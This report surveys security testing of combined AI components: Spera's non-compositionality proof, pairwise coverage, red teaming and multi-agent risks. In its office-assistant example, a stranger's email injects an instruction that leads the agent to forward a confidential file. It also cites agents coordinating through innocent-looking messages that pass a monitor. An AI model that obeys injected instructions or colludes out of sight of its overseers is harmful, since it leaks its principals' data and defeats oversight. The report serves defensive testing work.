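# Security testing of combined AI components: current practice, standards, and the needs of high-risk sectors

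## What it means to test a combination of AI components

Most AI products consist of several parts. An office assistant or a driver-assistance system, for example, combines one or more AI models with data sources, filters, tools and a good deal of ordinary software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of more than 100 participants, defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use.

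In this report, a component is any part of an AI system that someone can build, buy or test alone, such as a model, a document store, a tool, a filter or a module that processes sensor data. A composition is a particular set of components together with their connections, permissions and settings, so two companies that run the same assistant with different permissions run different compositions. Composition-level testing targets failures that arise from how components interact, rather than failures of any one component.

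Even ordinary products have many parts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a reference stack of 48 open-source projects in production use and counts 4,664 direct dependencies, 11,508 packages in all, and about 392 million lines of code. Nobody will test every combination of these, so testers need to find the combinations that matter.

### Two examples

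An AI office assistant might have four components: a language model, a store of company documents, an email reader and a tool that sends messages. When an employee asks it to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates, the model calls the email reader, looks up the contract in the document store, drafts a reply and passes it to the sending tool. The assistant is an AI agent because the model chooses and carries out the steps.

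Now a stranger sends the employee an email containing an instruction to forward a confidential file. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the attack works, the file leaves the company even though the email reader delivered the message accurately, the store returned a file the employee is allowed to see, and the sending tool sent what it received. A test of the model alone might reveal its weakness to such instructions, but the possible damage depends on what else the company has connected. Without a sending tool, the model would only have written an odd summary.

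The other example is a car approaching a stop sign. A camera supplies images, and a detector marks the signs in each one. A tracker links the marks from successive images into a single object with a position. A planner computes when the car should slow down, and the brakes slow it. This chain can be part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on.

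Later components in this chain can correct an error or make it worse before it affects the brakes. If the detector misses the sign in two images, the tracker may still hold the sign's position from earlier ones, and the car stops. But delays add up. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres a second, so it travels about 12.5 metres during three delays of 0.3 seconds, even if each delay is acceptable to the team responsible for that component. A detector's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will fail to stop.

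### Ways of joining the parts

The stop-sign system is a chain, in which each part feeds the next in a fixed order. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on checking AI agents, gives a clinical example in which one stage extracts findings from a record, the next rates their urgency, and the last drafts a note. A mistake in extraction passes undetected into the other two stages, and the system cannot go back because the order is fixed.

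The office assistant belongs to another family, models with tools, in which the order of steps can change from one run to the next. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, use the name compound AI systems for language models joined to tools, document retrievers, agents and the software that coordinates them. The parts of these systems often depend on each other in ways that no file records. For example, to let the assistant search documents by meaning, its document store uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, and keeps these lists in an index. The index works only with the embedding model that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if an operator updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the system raises no obvious error. It keeps answering, but from documents that match the question less well,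 and testing either part separately might not reveal the problem.

Several agents can also work together by passing messages and tasks. Suppose one agent can read salary records but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read the records. Each looks safe to the person who approved it, but if the two share a channel, they can together email the salary records, which neither could do alone. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of methods for tuning such products, notes that people often use the terms "compound AI system", "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" interchangeably, so a search for one term will miss work that uses the others.

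Model merging combines the parameters of several trained networks into one network without further training (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). The simplest method takes two models that started from the same trained model, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and averages them to get θ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Under standard assumptions, the loss of the merged model (its error on some chosen measure) exceeds the average loss of its two parent models by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. This bound is smaller when the parents' parameters are closer together, but it doesn't cover behaviour that the chosen measure leaves out.

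In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small Google model. One had been trained to classify requests by their level of harm, and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Across four standard merging methods, the merged models still refused 81–85% of the jailbreaks, but their accuracy at classifying harm was at most 12.9%. This is a single case study on a one-billion-parameter model, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. It does show why a tester cannot assume that a merged model will perform as well as its parents did. Merging also leaves no interface between components to inspect, so the tester has to examine the merged model from scratch.

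Finally, a model can be one step in an ordinary program, such as one that handles loan applications. The surrounding code requires the model's answers in a certain form and may filter or rewrite them, so users may see behaviour that differs greatly from the model's behaviour alone. Faults caused by interactions between components are much older than AI. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that caused several deaths in the 1980s because of a race condition, a software flaw in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors arise from interactions between components and data, and engineers often struggle to reproduce them.

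Real products combine these forms. The office assistant might run on merged weights, call a second agent to book travel, and be built into an ordinary mail program.

### Testing the parts, the joints and the whole

Software testers already have names for most of this. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic syllabus of an international certification body for testers, defines five test levels. Component testing examines parts in isolation, component integration testing examines their interfaces and interactions, and system testing examines the behaviour of the entire product. The other two levels cover connections to outside systems and acceptance by users.

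An integration test, in the sense used from here on, is a test of whether two or more joined components work together as specified. A system-level test is a test of the complete product, judged by its final behaviour, such as a collision or a data leak. Either can be an ordinary functional test, which checks that the product does its job, or an adversarial one, in which the tester looks for a way to make it misbehave. For the office assistant the possibilities look like this:

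| Level | Ordinary functional test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Does the document store return the right contract? | Does the model alone obey an instruction hidden in a text it should summarise? |
| Integration | Does the model give the sending tool a valid address and a complete draft? | Can text from the email reader change which file the model requests from the store? |
| System-level | Does the supplier receive a correct answer? | Can a stranger's email cause a confidential file to leave the company? |

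Composition-level testing has no row of its own because it is defined by its target, and a team can do it at the integration level or on the whole product. Unlike a routine integration test, it looks for failures that the specification does not rule out. For example, the email reader and the model can work together exactly as specified, and the assistant can still leak a file because nobody wrote down that the contents of an email must never determine a recipient. Composition-level testing still overlaps considerably with established practice. IEEE's *System testing*, a reference page from the engineers' association, gives the goal of system tests as finding "defects that emerge only when all subsystems operate together", which is close to the definition of composition-level testing.

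In red teaming, the best-known form of adversarial testing, people or programs play the attacker to find failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency adopted the practice for computer security in the 1980s. The paper criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it, and proposes separate exercises for the two. Spring and Bawa reserve the term "red teaming" for third-party evaluation, while many companies use it for work by their own staff.

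### How a whole-product test can leave most interactions untried

Suppose a team puts 500 requests through the finished office assistant and checks every reply. This is a system-level test because each request passes through the complete product. But if the test mailbox holds only friendly messages, the test never exercises the path from a hostile email to the document store to the sending tool, so all 500 replies can pass without the team discovering the leak.

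If the assistant has ten on/off settings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible compositions, and the 500 requests may all have gone to one of them. One of ISTQB's testing principles is that exhaustive testing is impossible except in trivial cases. Six well-chosen configurations are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings. However, the leak needs three settings at once (reading outside mail, access to confidential files, and sending without approval), so a plan built around pairs could miss it. Twelve configurations can cover every on/off combination of any three settings. The tester must also supply the right hostile email, perhaps more than once, because an agent given the same request twice may call its tools in a different order.

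For these reasons, readers learn little from a bare statement that a company "tested the system". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that evaluation reports should record the system's version, its environment, the task and the criteria for success, because results may depend heavily on the configuration.

### What a test checks, and when

Safety and security overlap but are not the same. Spring and Bawa cite definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, in which security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to harm a system, and safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A car that misses a stop sign in fog has a safety problem. If it misses the sign because somebody altered it to fool the detector, the car has a security problem, which could cause the same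 crash. Researchers tend to work on one or the other. Mirto and colleagues classed 61 papers mainly under safety, in a broad sense that includes attacks. Of these, 23 dealt with functional safety, 29 with attacks and only nine with both.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. An assistant might pass verification because it sends mail only to well-formed addresses, but fail validation because it sends out confidential files that the company needed to keep internal. Interaction failures often occur in systems that meet their specification but not people's needs. Mirto and colleagues note that goals such as "use tools safely" depend on context, and nobody can write them out completely as rules for inputs and outputs.

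Proactive testing takes place before release and again after each change, whereas much security work starts with an incident. Majumdar and colleagues would start even earlier, by having red teams question a design before anyone builds it. Under ISTQB's guidance, a team that repairs a fault runs a confirmation test to check that the fault is gone, and regression tests to check whether the repair broke something else. Regression testing is harder for AI products because a part can change without the team's knowledge. An outside provider may replace a model but keep its name, and the customer's prompts and filters then run with a model that nobody tested them against. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical product whose answers get worse after two weeks in which its owners rebuilt the document index, tightened a filter and edited the model's standing instructions. Unless the logs record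 which versions produced each answer, the team can hardly tell which change caused the decline. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of 262 papers focused mainly on whether test evidence stays valid over time.

### Three views and four questions

One view is that testing combinations of AI components should be a separate duty. It rests on a proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) that, in a formal model of AI capabilities, two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result individually can reach it together. Spring and Bawa defend a second view, that AI testing belongs within established software system testing, with adapted tools but no parallel process. A third view is that tests before release cannot cover all the possible combinations, so developers should limit what the design allows and check the product in operation. Mirto and colleagues' proposals for bounded autonomy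 and runtime monitoring can be used to support this third view, although they want monitoring to supplement testing, not replace it.

These camps disagree on four questions: whether component tests miss much that matters in practice; whether security teams already test combinations, perhaps under another name; whether the rules already require such testing; and whether companies can afford it. Rules can take effect through conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements, or through type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model once its maker has shown that it meets the rules. They can also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Cost is a concern because just ten on/off options give a single product 1,024 possible configurations.

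## The case for testing combinations as a duty of their own

Supporters of a separate duty argue that the common practice of testing each component cannot guarantee a safe product, even if every component passes, because some dangers arise only when several components are present. Spera makes this claim most precisely, with a proof that safety is "non-compositional", meaning that safe components do not always make a safe product.

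### Capabilities, rules and a three-point example

In Spera's model, an AI system has a set of capabilities and a set of rules. A capability is anything the system can do or call on, such as recognising speech or querying a database, and may come from a model, a tool, an outside service or a person. A rule specifies which capabilities together produce another. The paper's running example is a travel assistant that can work out the best price for a trip only when it has all three of the flight search, the hotel search and the customer's profile.

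Engineers often draw dependencies as arrows from one capability to another, where each arrow means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a diagram can't show that a capability requires two others together without adding an artificial point for the pair. Spera instead uses a directed hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several capabilities and takes effect only when the system has all of them.

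The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Computing it means starting with A, adding the result of every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. The travel assistant starts with two capabilities, reading a request and looking up the customer's profile, and after five rounds it has all twelve in the example. The modeller marks certain capabilities as forbidden, and a starting set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

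The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → f. One agent holds u₁ and another holds u₂. The rule can't fire for the first agent, which lacks u₂, or for the second, which lacks u₁. Once they combine what they hold, it fires:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

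The proof depends on the joint requirement. If every rule had a single precondition, each result could be traced back to one capability in the starting set, and the agent holding that capability could have reached the result alone. Then cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe agents would always stay safe together.

The office assistant fits the same pattern with one more precondition. Let m stand for reading mail from strangers, c for opening confidential files and s for sending mail without approval. The rule is {m, c, s} → leak. Of the eight subsets of these capabilities, only the full set leads to a leak. More generally, if a danger needs k capabilities together, every test of fewer than k capabilities will miss it.

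A real assistant with all three capabilities won't leak a file every time a hostile email arrives, because its language model may ignore the email's instruction. The rules in Spera's model show what can happen but not how often. Spera leaves probabilistic rules to future work.

### How far the proof reaches

Spera acknowledges that the central fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known it about Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with several conditions and one conclusion. Security researchers have spent decades studying how attackers combine small privileges into larger ones. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the model is equivalent to a restricted form of Datalog, a rule language from database research. The age of the mathematics does little to weaken the case for the duty, because an old result can still apply to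 a new kind of product. The equivalence also lets anyone checking such a product use existing algorithms.

The counterexample shows that a product can be unsafe even if every component passed its tests, but it does not show how many real combinations are dangerous. Spera's claim that better component design cannot patch the failure is too strong when applied to products. In the office example, a vendor could build a sending tool that always asks for approval, and the leak would disappear from the model. But the vendor could not have learned from tests of the sending tool alone that approval mattered.

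A bigger difficulty for testers is that the proof takes the rules as given. Once somebody has written down {m, c, s} → leak, a simple program finds the danger immediately, but nobody at the office had written it down. Spera lists learning such rules from records of past tool use as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a team has to find most of these rules by studying the design carefully and experimenting.

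The model also has no good way to represent protection. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so a combination can become more dangerous but never less. If the office installs a filter that strips instructions out of incoming mail, the product becomes safer, but adding the filter to the set doesn't remove the leak from the model. Someone has to delete or rewrite the rule by hand, which requires already knowing that the filter works. Real products contain many such components, and a tester who relied on the model alone would overlook the faults that they catch.

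Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public collections, and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Spera says this figure shows that joint requirements are common, not that any safety incident occurred. It is therefore not the share of unsafe combinations. For example, a travel assistant that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight would count towards the 42.6%, although this requirement is not unsafe.

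The 42.6% figure is provisional, even as a measure of joint requirements. In the collection with the higher rate, an automatic rule identified the requirements, and two annotators checked a tenth of the records. The same team processed both collections, and a planned repeat on two other collections had produced no results when the paper appeared. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and discloses that a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. None of this affects the proof, which any reader can check in a minute or two, but it is a reason to want outside replication of the 42.6% figure and of the claims about practical value.

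The theorem alone also doesn't establish the duty. It covers checks on separate components, not system-level tests of the finished assistant. A company could accept the proof and reply that it already tests the whole product. Supporters of the duty therefore need a further argument for why ordinary system-level tests might work poorly for AI agents.

### Where ordinary tests come under strain

Mirto and colleagues supply most of that argument. They describe five mismatches between what simplified, component-focused testing assumes and how agents behave. Applied to the office assistant, the mismatches look like this:

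| Mismatch | What the tests assume | What happens in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. | The same request can lead to different tool calls on different days. |
| Decomposition | Component tests, plus integration tests of a limited set of interactions, support claims about the whole. | The leak comes from the way the model strings together the email reader, the document store and the sending tool. |
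| Specification | Engineers can write the requirements as explicit properties of inputs and outputs. | "Tell suppliers only what they need to know" depends on the supplier and the contract. |
| Environment | Testers can reproduce working conditions with stable stand-ins. | Strangers write the emails, and colleagues keep changing the files. |
| Time | Testers can establish correctness before release. | The assistant remembers earlier requests, and its tools change. |

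In the paper's hospital example, a patient reports a new symptom after surgery. An agent looks up the patient's laboratory results, classifies the symptom as routine and drafts advice to change a medication, without alerting the staff. The lookup tool returns a well-formed record, the classifier meets its accuracy target on its own test data, and the message reads well. But the laboratory results are 105 minutes old, past the 60-minute limit for medication decisions. Each component passes its own tests, but the sequence as a whole is unsafe. Mirto and colleagues constructed this case and chose the 60-minute limit for illustration, so it shows how such a failure can happen but is not evidence of how often it happens in hospitals.

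They also concede that established practice already covers much of this. Engineers who build control systems have long tested for feedback, delays and stale data, and software testers have long dealt with programs that behave differently from run to run. They consider three problems new, or at least worse, in agents. An agent's possible actions are open-ended, so nobody can list all the acceptable sequences in advance. Its components often coordinate through natural language, which serves as a contract that nobody specified and that can change without notice. And because the agent has memory, what happened last month may alter what it does today.

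Mirto and colleagues want to keep component tests, interface checks and fault injection (deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds). But they argue that none of these methods can turn assurances about components into an assurance about a whole sequence of actions. That supports extra testing, though a company could do it within its ordinary system tests. Whether a separate duty is needed depends on whether companies would do this testing without one.

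### What researchers have published

Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers, most of them from a search of five databases that returned 4,767 distinct records. They assigned each paper to one main subject. The largest group, 105 papers, deals with behaviour, meaning roughly whether an agent goes about its task competently and consistently. Of these, 97 contribute a benchmark, a scored test on a set of tasks. Another 47 papers deal with several agents working together. Of these, 36 contribute a benchmark, and none contributes a structured assurance argument of the kind found in a safety case.

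The smallest group in the map, with 14 papers, covers whether test evidence stays valid over time. Seven of these papers date from before 2025 and make up about 13% of the map's papers from that period. The other seven date from 2025 onward and make up about 3%. Work on this subject continued at a low level while research on the performance of agents grew very quickly. This is probably the map's most useful finding in support of a separate duty, because combinations change whenever a supplier updates a part.

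The counts need careful interpretation, though. One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected papers. A second reviewer classified the remaining 262 papers and agreed with the first on 226. The team did not grade the quality of the studies, so many of the 105 papers on behaviour could be weak, and the 14 on time could be excellent. Some of the pattern also comes from the categories, because papers that measure an agent's capability belong under "behaviour" by definition, and measuring capability usually means building a benchmark.

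More importantly, the map covers only publications. A car maker or a bank might retest its AI products after every update and never write a paper about it. The map can show that researchers have published few methods for companies to keep their evidence current, but it can't show that companies neglect the problem.

### Red teams and networks of agents

Majumdar and colleagues argue that, in practice, AI red teams neglect the system around the model. They draw on the history of red teaming, experience in computer security and other people's studies. Their paper includes no survey of how red teams spend their time, so they could be right only about the best-known exercises.

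They propose that, during design, the red team ask how a product's components might interact in unexpected ways and how someone could corrupt the data passing between them. For the development stage, they treat each point where an AI component connects to an existing system as a place where an attacker might manipulate an input, intercept an output or exploit a weakness in the protocol. Integration tests should therefore include hostile scenarios as well as checks that the connection works.

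They also want model testers and system testers to share their findings with each other. If the model testers discover that the office assistant tends to obey instructions hidden in document footers, the system testers should find out which tools those instructions could make it use. If the system testers learn that the assistant can now issue refunds, the model testers can try a new kind of request. When separate companies make the model and the product, this exchange may not happen unless a contract or a rule provides for it.

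Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that computer security methods may not transfer well to probabilistic systems, and that tools for mapping interactions across components still need developing. They also follow CISA in treating AI red teaming as one part of established software testing. Someone who opposes a separate duty could adopt nearly all of their recommendations.

The argument broadens when the components are agents with some independence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) considers networks of agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect each other through messages or a shared environment. Its central claim is that "individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems". In one of its examples, which involves no attacker, an agent with access to sensitive records writes a summary, and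 a second agent with fewer permissions reads it to do its own job. The second agent never opens a restricted file, and its permissions would pass a test, but it now has information that those permissions were supposed to keep from it.

They cite the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a large-scale precedent. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. As they acknowledge, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. These algorithms were also much simpler than today's agents. The case makes it plausible that automated traders can worsen each other's effects, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific.

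Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they are anticipating threats, many of which have not yet been widely observed. This is useful because designers can still change the protocols through which agents communicate, but regulators can't learn from the paper how large the problem is today. The authors cite Spera's theorem when they call the certification of separate components structurally insufficient, so the two papers don't independently support that claim. They also allow that a network of agents might be more robust than a single agent if the agents can make up for each other's failures.

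Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on tests of combinations. Agents might coordinate through messages that look innocent to an observer who can read every word, so a tester could watch a harmful combination at work and pass it. For such threats, they recommend limits on permissions, protocols and shared resources, so that the damage stays bounded even if nobody detects the coordination. They still want red-team exercises in a closed test environment before deployment, as one safeguard among several.

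### What the duty would involve

None of these papers drafts a legal duty, but their proposals together describe fairly definite work. It would begin with a list of named interactions. For the office assistant, one entry might be "text in outside mail can influence which file the model requests". For each entry, the team would record which capabilities the interaction joins, what must never result from it, and which test covers it. An auditor could then see which interactions nobody had tested.

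Part of this list could consist of minimal unsafe sets, a concept from Spera's model. A minimal unsafe set is a group of capabilities that together reach something forbidden, but that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. The office assistant's m, c and s form such a set. Within the model, every composition that contains a minimal unsafe set is unsafe, so a company could check each new product against the sets it already knows, although compiling a complete list can take a lot of work for a large system.

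The team would then test the named interactions under attack. In the office, the tester might control only the content of an incoming email and try to affect a choice that another component makes later. Mirto and colleagues would add cases without an attacker, in which one agent's well-meant action causes another to fail, and would vary the agents' roles and the order and timing of messages. Some tests of this kind already exist. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe PEAR, a benchmark that examines the boundary between a planning agent and the agent that carries out its plan, including prompt injection and privacy leaks that exploit the channel between them. PEAR covers only that arrangement of agents.

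Finally, test results would expire after certain changes to the system. Mirto and colleagues want developers to state which kinds of change invalidate an earlier result, which signals should serve as a warning, and how much testing must follow. They single out changes to an agent's memory, retrieved material, tool versions and formats, environment, and workload. If the office replaces the model that indexes its documents, for example, it should repeat the tests of which files the assistant retrieves, but it need not repeat the test that the sending tool rejects malformed addresses.

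In the formal model, such partial retesting takes little computation. Spera shows in the follow-up paper that after a change, a program can update its map of what a system may safely acquire without recomputing it for every capability, and that the computation required grows with the number of items affected. Real components are harder to retest in part. A new version of the language model at the centre of the assistant may respond differently to any input, and every interaction that passes through the model would then need testing again.

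## The case for existing system tests, or for limits on the design

One objection to a separate duty to test combined components is that engineers were joining parts into products long before AI agents existed, and their methods already deal with combinations. Another is that no method lets a team test enough combinations, so a company should limit what its product can do and monitor it in operation.

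### Testing in stages

In staged testing, each level builds on evidence from the level below. A team tests every component thoroughly, tests the joined components only for problems that joining could introduce, and tests the complete product for whatever remains. Suppose each of the office assistant's four components has 1,000 test cases. Testing the components separately takes 4,000 runs, but testing every combination of cases would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. Staging lets the team skip nearly all of these. Once tests have shown that the document store returns the right file for 1,000 queries, the team does not need to repeat those queries for each possible email.

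*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for this shortcut. First, a component's behaviour in tests must reliably predict its behaviour inside the product, so that any difference is limited and engineers can trace it to how they joined the parts. Second, engineers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole from its components and their specified interactions.

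### Contracts between parts

Engineers can meet both conditions by writing contracts between components. A contract states that a component guarantees a certain output if its inputs meet certain assumptions. In the stop-sign example, engineers might decide that the car must start braking within 0.6 seconds of a sign coming into view, and allot 0.2 seconds each to the detector, the tracker and the planner. The detector's contract might guarantee a report within 0.2 seconds if the image is sharp and the sign is at least 20 pixels wide. Each supplier can then test its own part, and the engineers can add up the delays without driving the car. They must also check that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumptions, and that the camera delivers sharp images in rain.

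Spera counts contracts among the approaches closest to the capability model but points to two differences. Contracts let engineers verify a fixed composition against a property specified in advance, whereas the capability model covers sets that keep growing. And the failure in Spera's theorem can occur even when every component keeps its guarantee.

A defender of contracts can fairly reply that adding the missing clause would expose the leak on paper, before any test, although somebody still has to think of the clause. If the sending tool's contract assumes that outside mail never influences the choice of file, engineers have to show that the model guarantees this, and they will find that it doesn't. Spera's model has the same limitation, because somebody has to think of the rule {m, c, s} → leak.

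Developers also cannot guarantee that a language model will comply with its contract every time. Richard and colleagues describe probabilistic contracts, which require an agent to comply with at least a stated probability. If each of five components breaks its contract in at most 1% of cases, at most 5% of cases will involve any breach, even if the failures are related. But this limit holds only if the 1% measured in tests also applies to the inputs that each component receives inside the product. An attacker who discovers the one kind of email in a hundred that makes a model break its contract can send that kind every time.

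### One testing process for all software

Spring and Bawa defend the established approach by answering three common claims about why AI is different. They reply that safety risks have existed since software was first used in medical devices, and that designers of automated braking software already have to allow for unexpected conditions such as slippery roads, sudden pedestrians and drivers who follow too closely. They also point out that other software can be unpredictable. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of a machine. They therefore see no difference large enough to justify a drastically different approach, and argue that a single process would save companies time and money.

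The braking example is probably their best, because engineers test brakes even though nobody can list everything that can happen on a road. But a brake controller has fixed sensors and a narrow job, while the office assistant receives its instructions in the same language as the material it reads and may have new tools next month.

Spring and Bawa's appeal to Rice's theorem is weaker. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It holds even for programs with no randomness, so it doesn't support their claim that software is "fundamentally probabilistic". Engineers can also prove many things about particular programs. Overall, Spring and Bawa make a fair case that established testing could accommodate AI, but they offer no evidence that companies which follow it test how an assistant's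 tools affect each other.

Industry groups made a related case to NIST in September 2025, when it sought comments on an outline for a standard on AI testing. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed a framework that would help practitioners choose suitable techniques without prescribing methods. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that voluntary standards can keep up with rapid technical change. These arguments have some merit, since NIST placed specific methods in an appendix to its *Outline* partly because some of them were immature, and a rule that required an immature method would be hard to correct.

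Yet both letters ask for more adversarial testing, and TechNet wants it to be a core step for high-risk systems rather than an optional one. TechNet also suggests testing whether agents can safely interact with databases, outside systems and other agents, which amounts to composition-level testing. The letters carry the same date and share most of their recommendations, so they are better read as one position. Industry resists rules about how to test. Requiring companies to test certain interactions, but letting them choose the methods, would answer much of this objection, though it would not satisfy the Chamber's preference for voluntary standards.

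### Where agents break the chain of evidence

Richard and colleagues examine AI agents that help commanders direct military operations, a difficult case for the established approach to testing. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised "rigorous testing". To see what such a promise can mean, the team reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that staged testing works.

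In an ordinary product, engineers specify the interface between two components during design, but the interface between two agents depends on what the first writes and how the second interprets it. The second agent therefore no longer receives the inputs that its testers supplied, which undermines the first condition of staged testing. The second condition fails because engineers need specified interactions to work out how the whole system will behave, and nobody has specified them.

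The paper describes four pathways through which this can cause trouble:

- **Emergence.** The agents together behave in a way that testers cannot trace to any one of them. The support here is mostly conceptual: guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and a distinction in earlier research between emergent capabilities and emergent goals.
- **Joint inconsistency.** Outputs that are valid individually contradict each other. In a constructed example, three agents plan the supplies, the strikes and the intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan is sound, but the plans may assume different positions for the same forces.
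- **Propagation.** An error passes from agent to agent and gains authority each time. From several studies, the team concludes that whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are arranged than on the error itself.
- **Configuration.** The wiring influences results as strongly as the components do. Two studies from 2026 found that the choice of framework, the software that coordinates the agents, affects performance about as much as the choice of model.

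Configuration has the firmest support of the four, because those studies measured the effect directly, although they measured success at tasks and not safety.

A test of the whole assembly might not distinguish a better arrangement from a lucky one. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. This is as much a problem for supporters of a separate duty as for defenders of existing system tests, since either kind of test is unreliable unless the team repeats it often enough.

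The paper's account of these problems rests on inference from the properties of agents and from descriptions of testing methods, not on operational tests. It also draws only on public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

Many of the remedies it proposes are also old, such as fault injection and fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of slightly malformed inputs). This supports Spring and Bawa's position. But the team also endorses a rule that any change to the membership or structure of a group of agents should reopen the approval of the whole group. Under this rule, certifying only an added agent would not be enough. Although a company could adopt the rule within its existing process, it is very close to what supporters of a separate duty want.

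### Counting the combinations

One argument for limiting the design is that a product can have too many configurations to test. A product with eight components, each available in three versions, has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations. Testing them all at one hour each would take about nine months of continuous running, and some of the versions would be out of date before the end.

Pairwise testing reduces this number by requiring only that each version of a component appear at least once with each version of every other component. Eight components form 28 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions, so there are 28 × 9 = 252 combinations to cover. Each test covers 28 of them, one for each pair of components, so at least nine tests are necessary.

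Fifteen tests are enough to cover every pair. The versions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the eight components are split into two groups of four. The first nine tests come from letting a and b each take the values 0, 1 and 2. In each of these tests, components 1 to 4 use versions a, b, a + b and a + 2b, where any total of 3 or more is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. Any two of these four components then meet in all nine combinations of versions. Components 5 to 8 copy the versions of components 1 to 4, in the same order. This covers every pair except those in which a component and its copy have different versions. Six more tests cover these, with the whole first group on one version and the whole second group on another.

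This greatly reduces the number of tests but leaves many larger combinations untested. With eight components that have three versions each, there are 56 × 27 = 1,512 ways to choose three components and a version of each. Each test covers 56 of these combinations, so fifteen tests cover at most 840 and leave at least 672, or 44%, untested. Covering them all takes at least 27 tests.

An agent can also pass a test of a dangerous combination by luck. If a failure occurs in one run in 20, the team needs 59 runs of that configuration for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating each of the fifteen tests 59 times takes 885 runs, which many companies could manage. Doing the same for all 6,561 configurations takes 387,099 runs.

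How much pairwise testing misses in practice depends on how many components a typical fault involves. Richard and colleagues note that the method assumes most interactions involve only a few factors, and that nobody has validated this assumption for systems of agents. Some evidence comes from *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 subsets of five additions to a language model: planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection (the model evaluating its own work). On questions that require combining several facts, a formula that gave each addition a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation in a small model's scores. Adding a term for every pair made the formula worse at predicting subsets it had not been fitted to.

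This gives some support for running only a few tests, but the same data contain exceptions. Over ten repetitions, tool use alone scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the score to 0.215, and adding reflection alone lowered it to 0.193. If the two losses added up, using all three components would give 0.175, but the actual score was 0.220. Liu also reports a possible interaction among the three components that pairs cannot explain, though it comes from a single round of tests and its confidence interval barely excludes zero.

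The effect of reflection also depended on the underlying model. In single rounds of tests, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters by 0.072 and raised the score of one with 70 billion by the same amount. A team that tested reflection only on the small model would have been wrong to expect the same effect on the large one.

Liu measured performance, not security. A formula that explains over 90% of the variation in average scores can still fail to predict that one rare combination will leak a file.

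### How hard it is to find the dangerous sets

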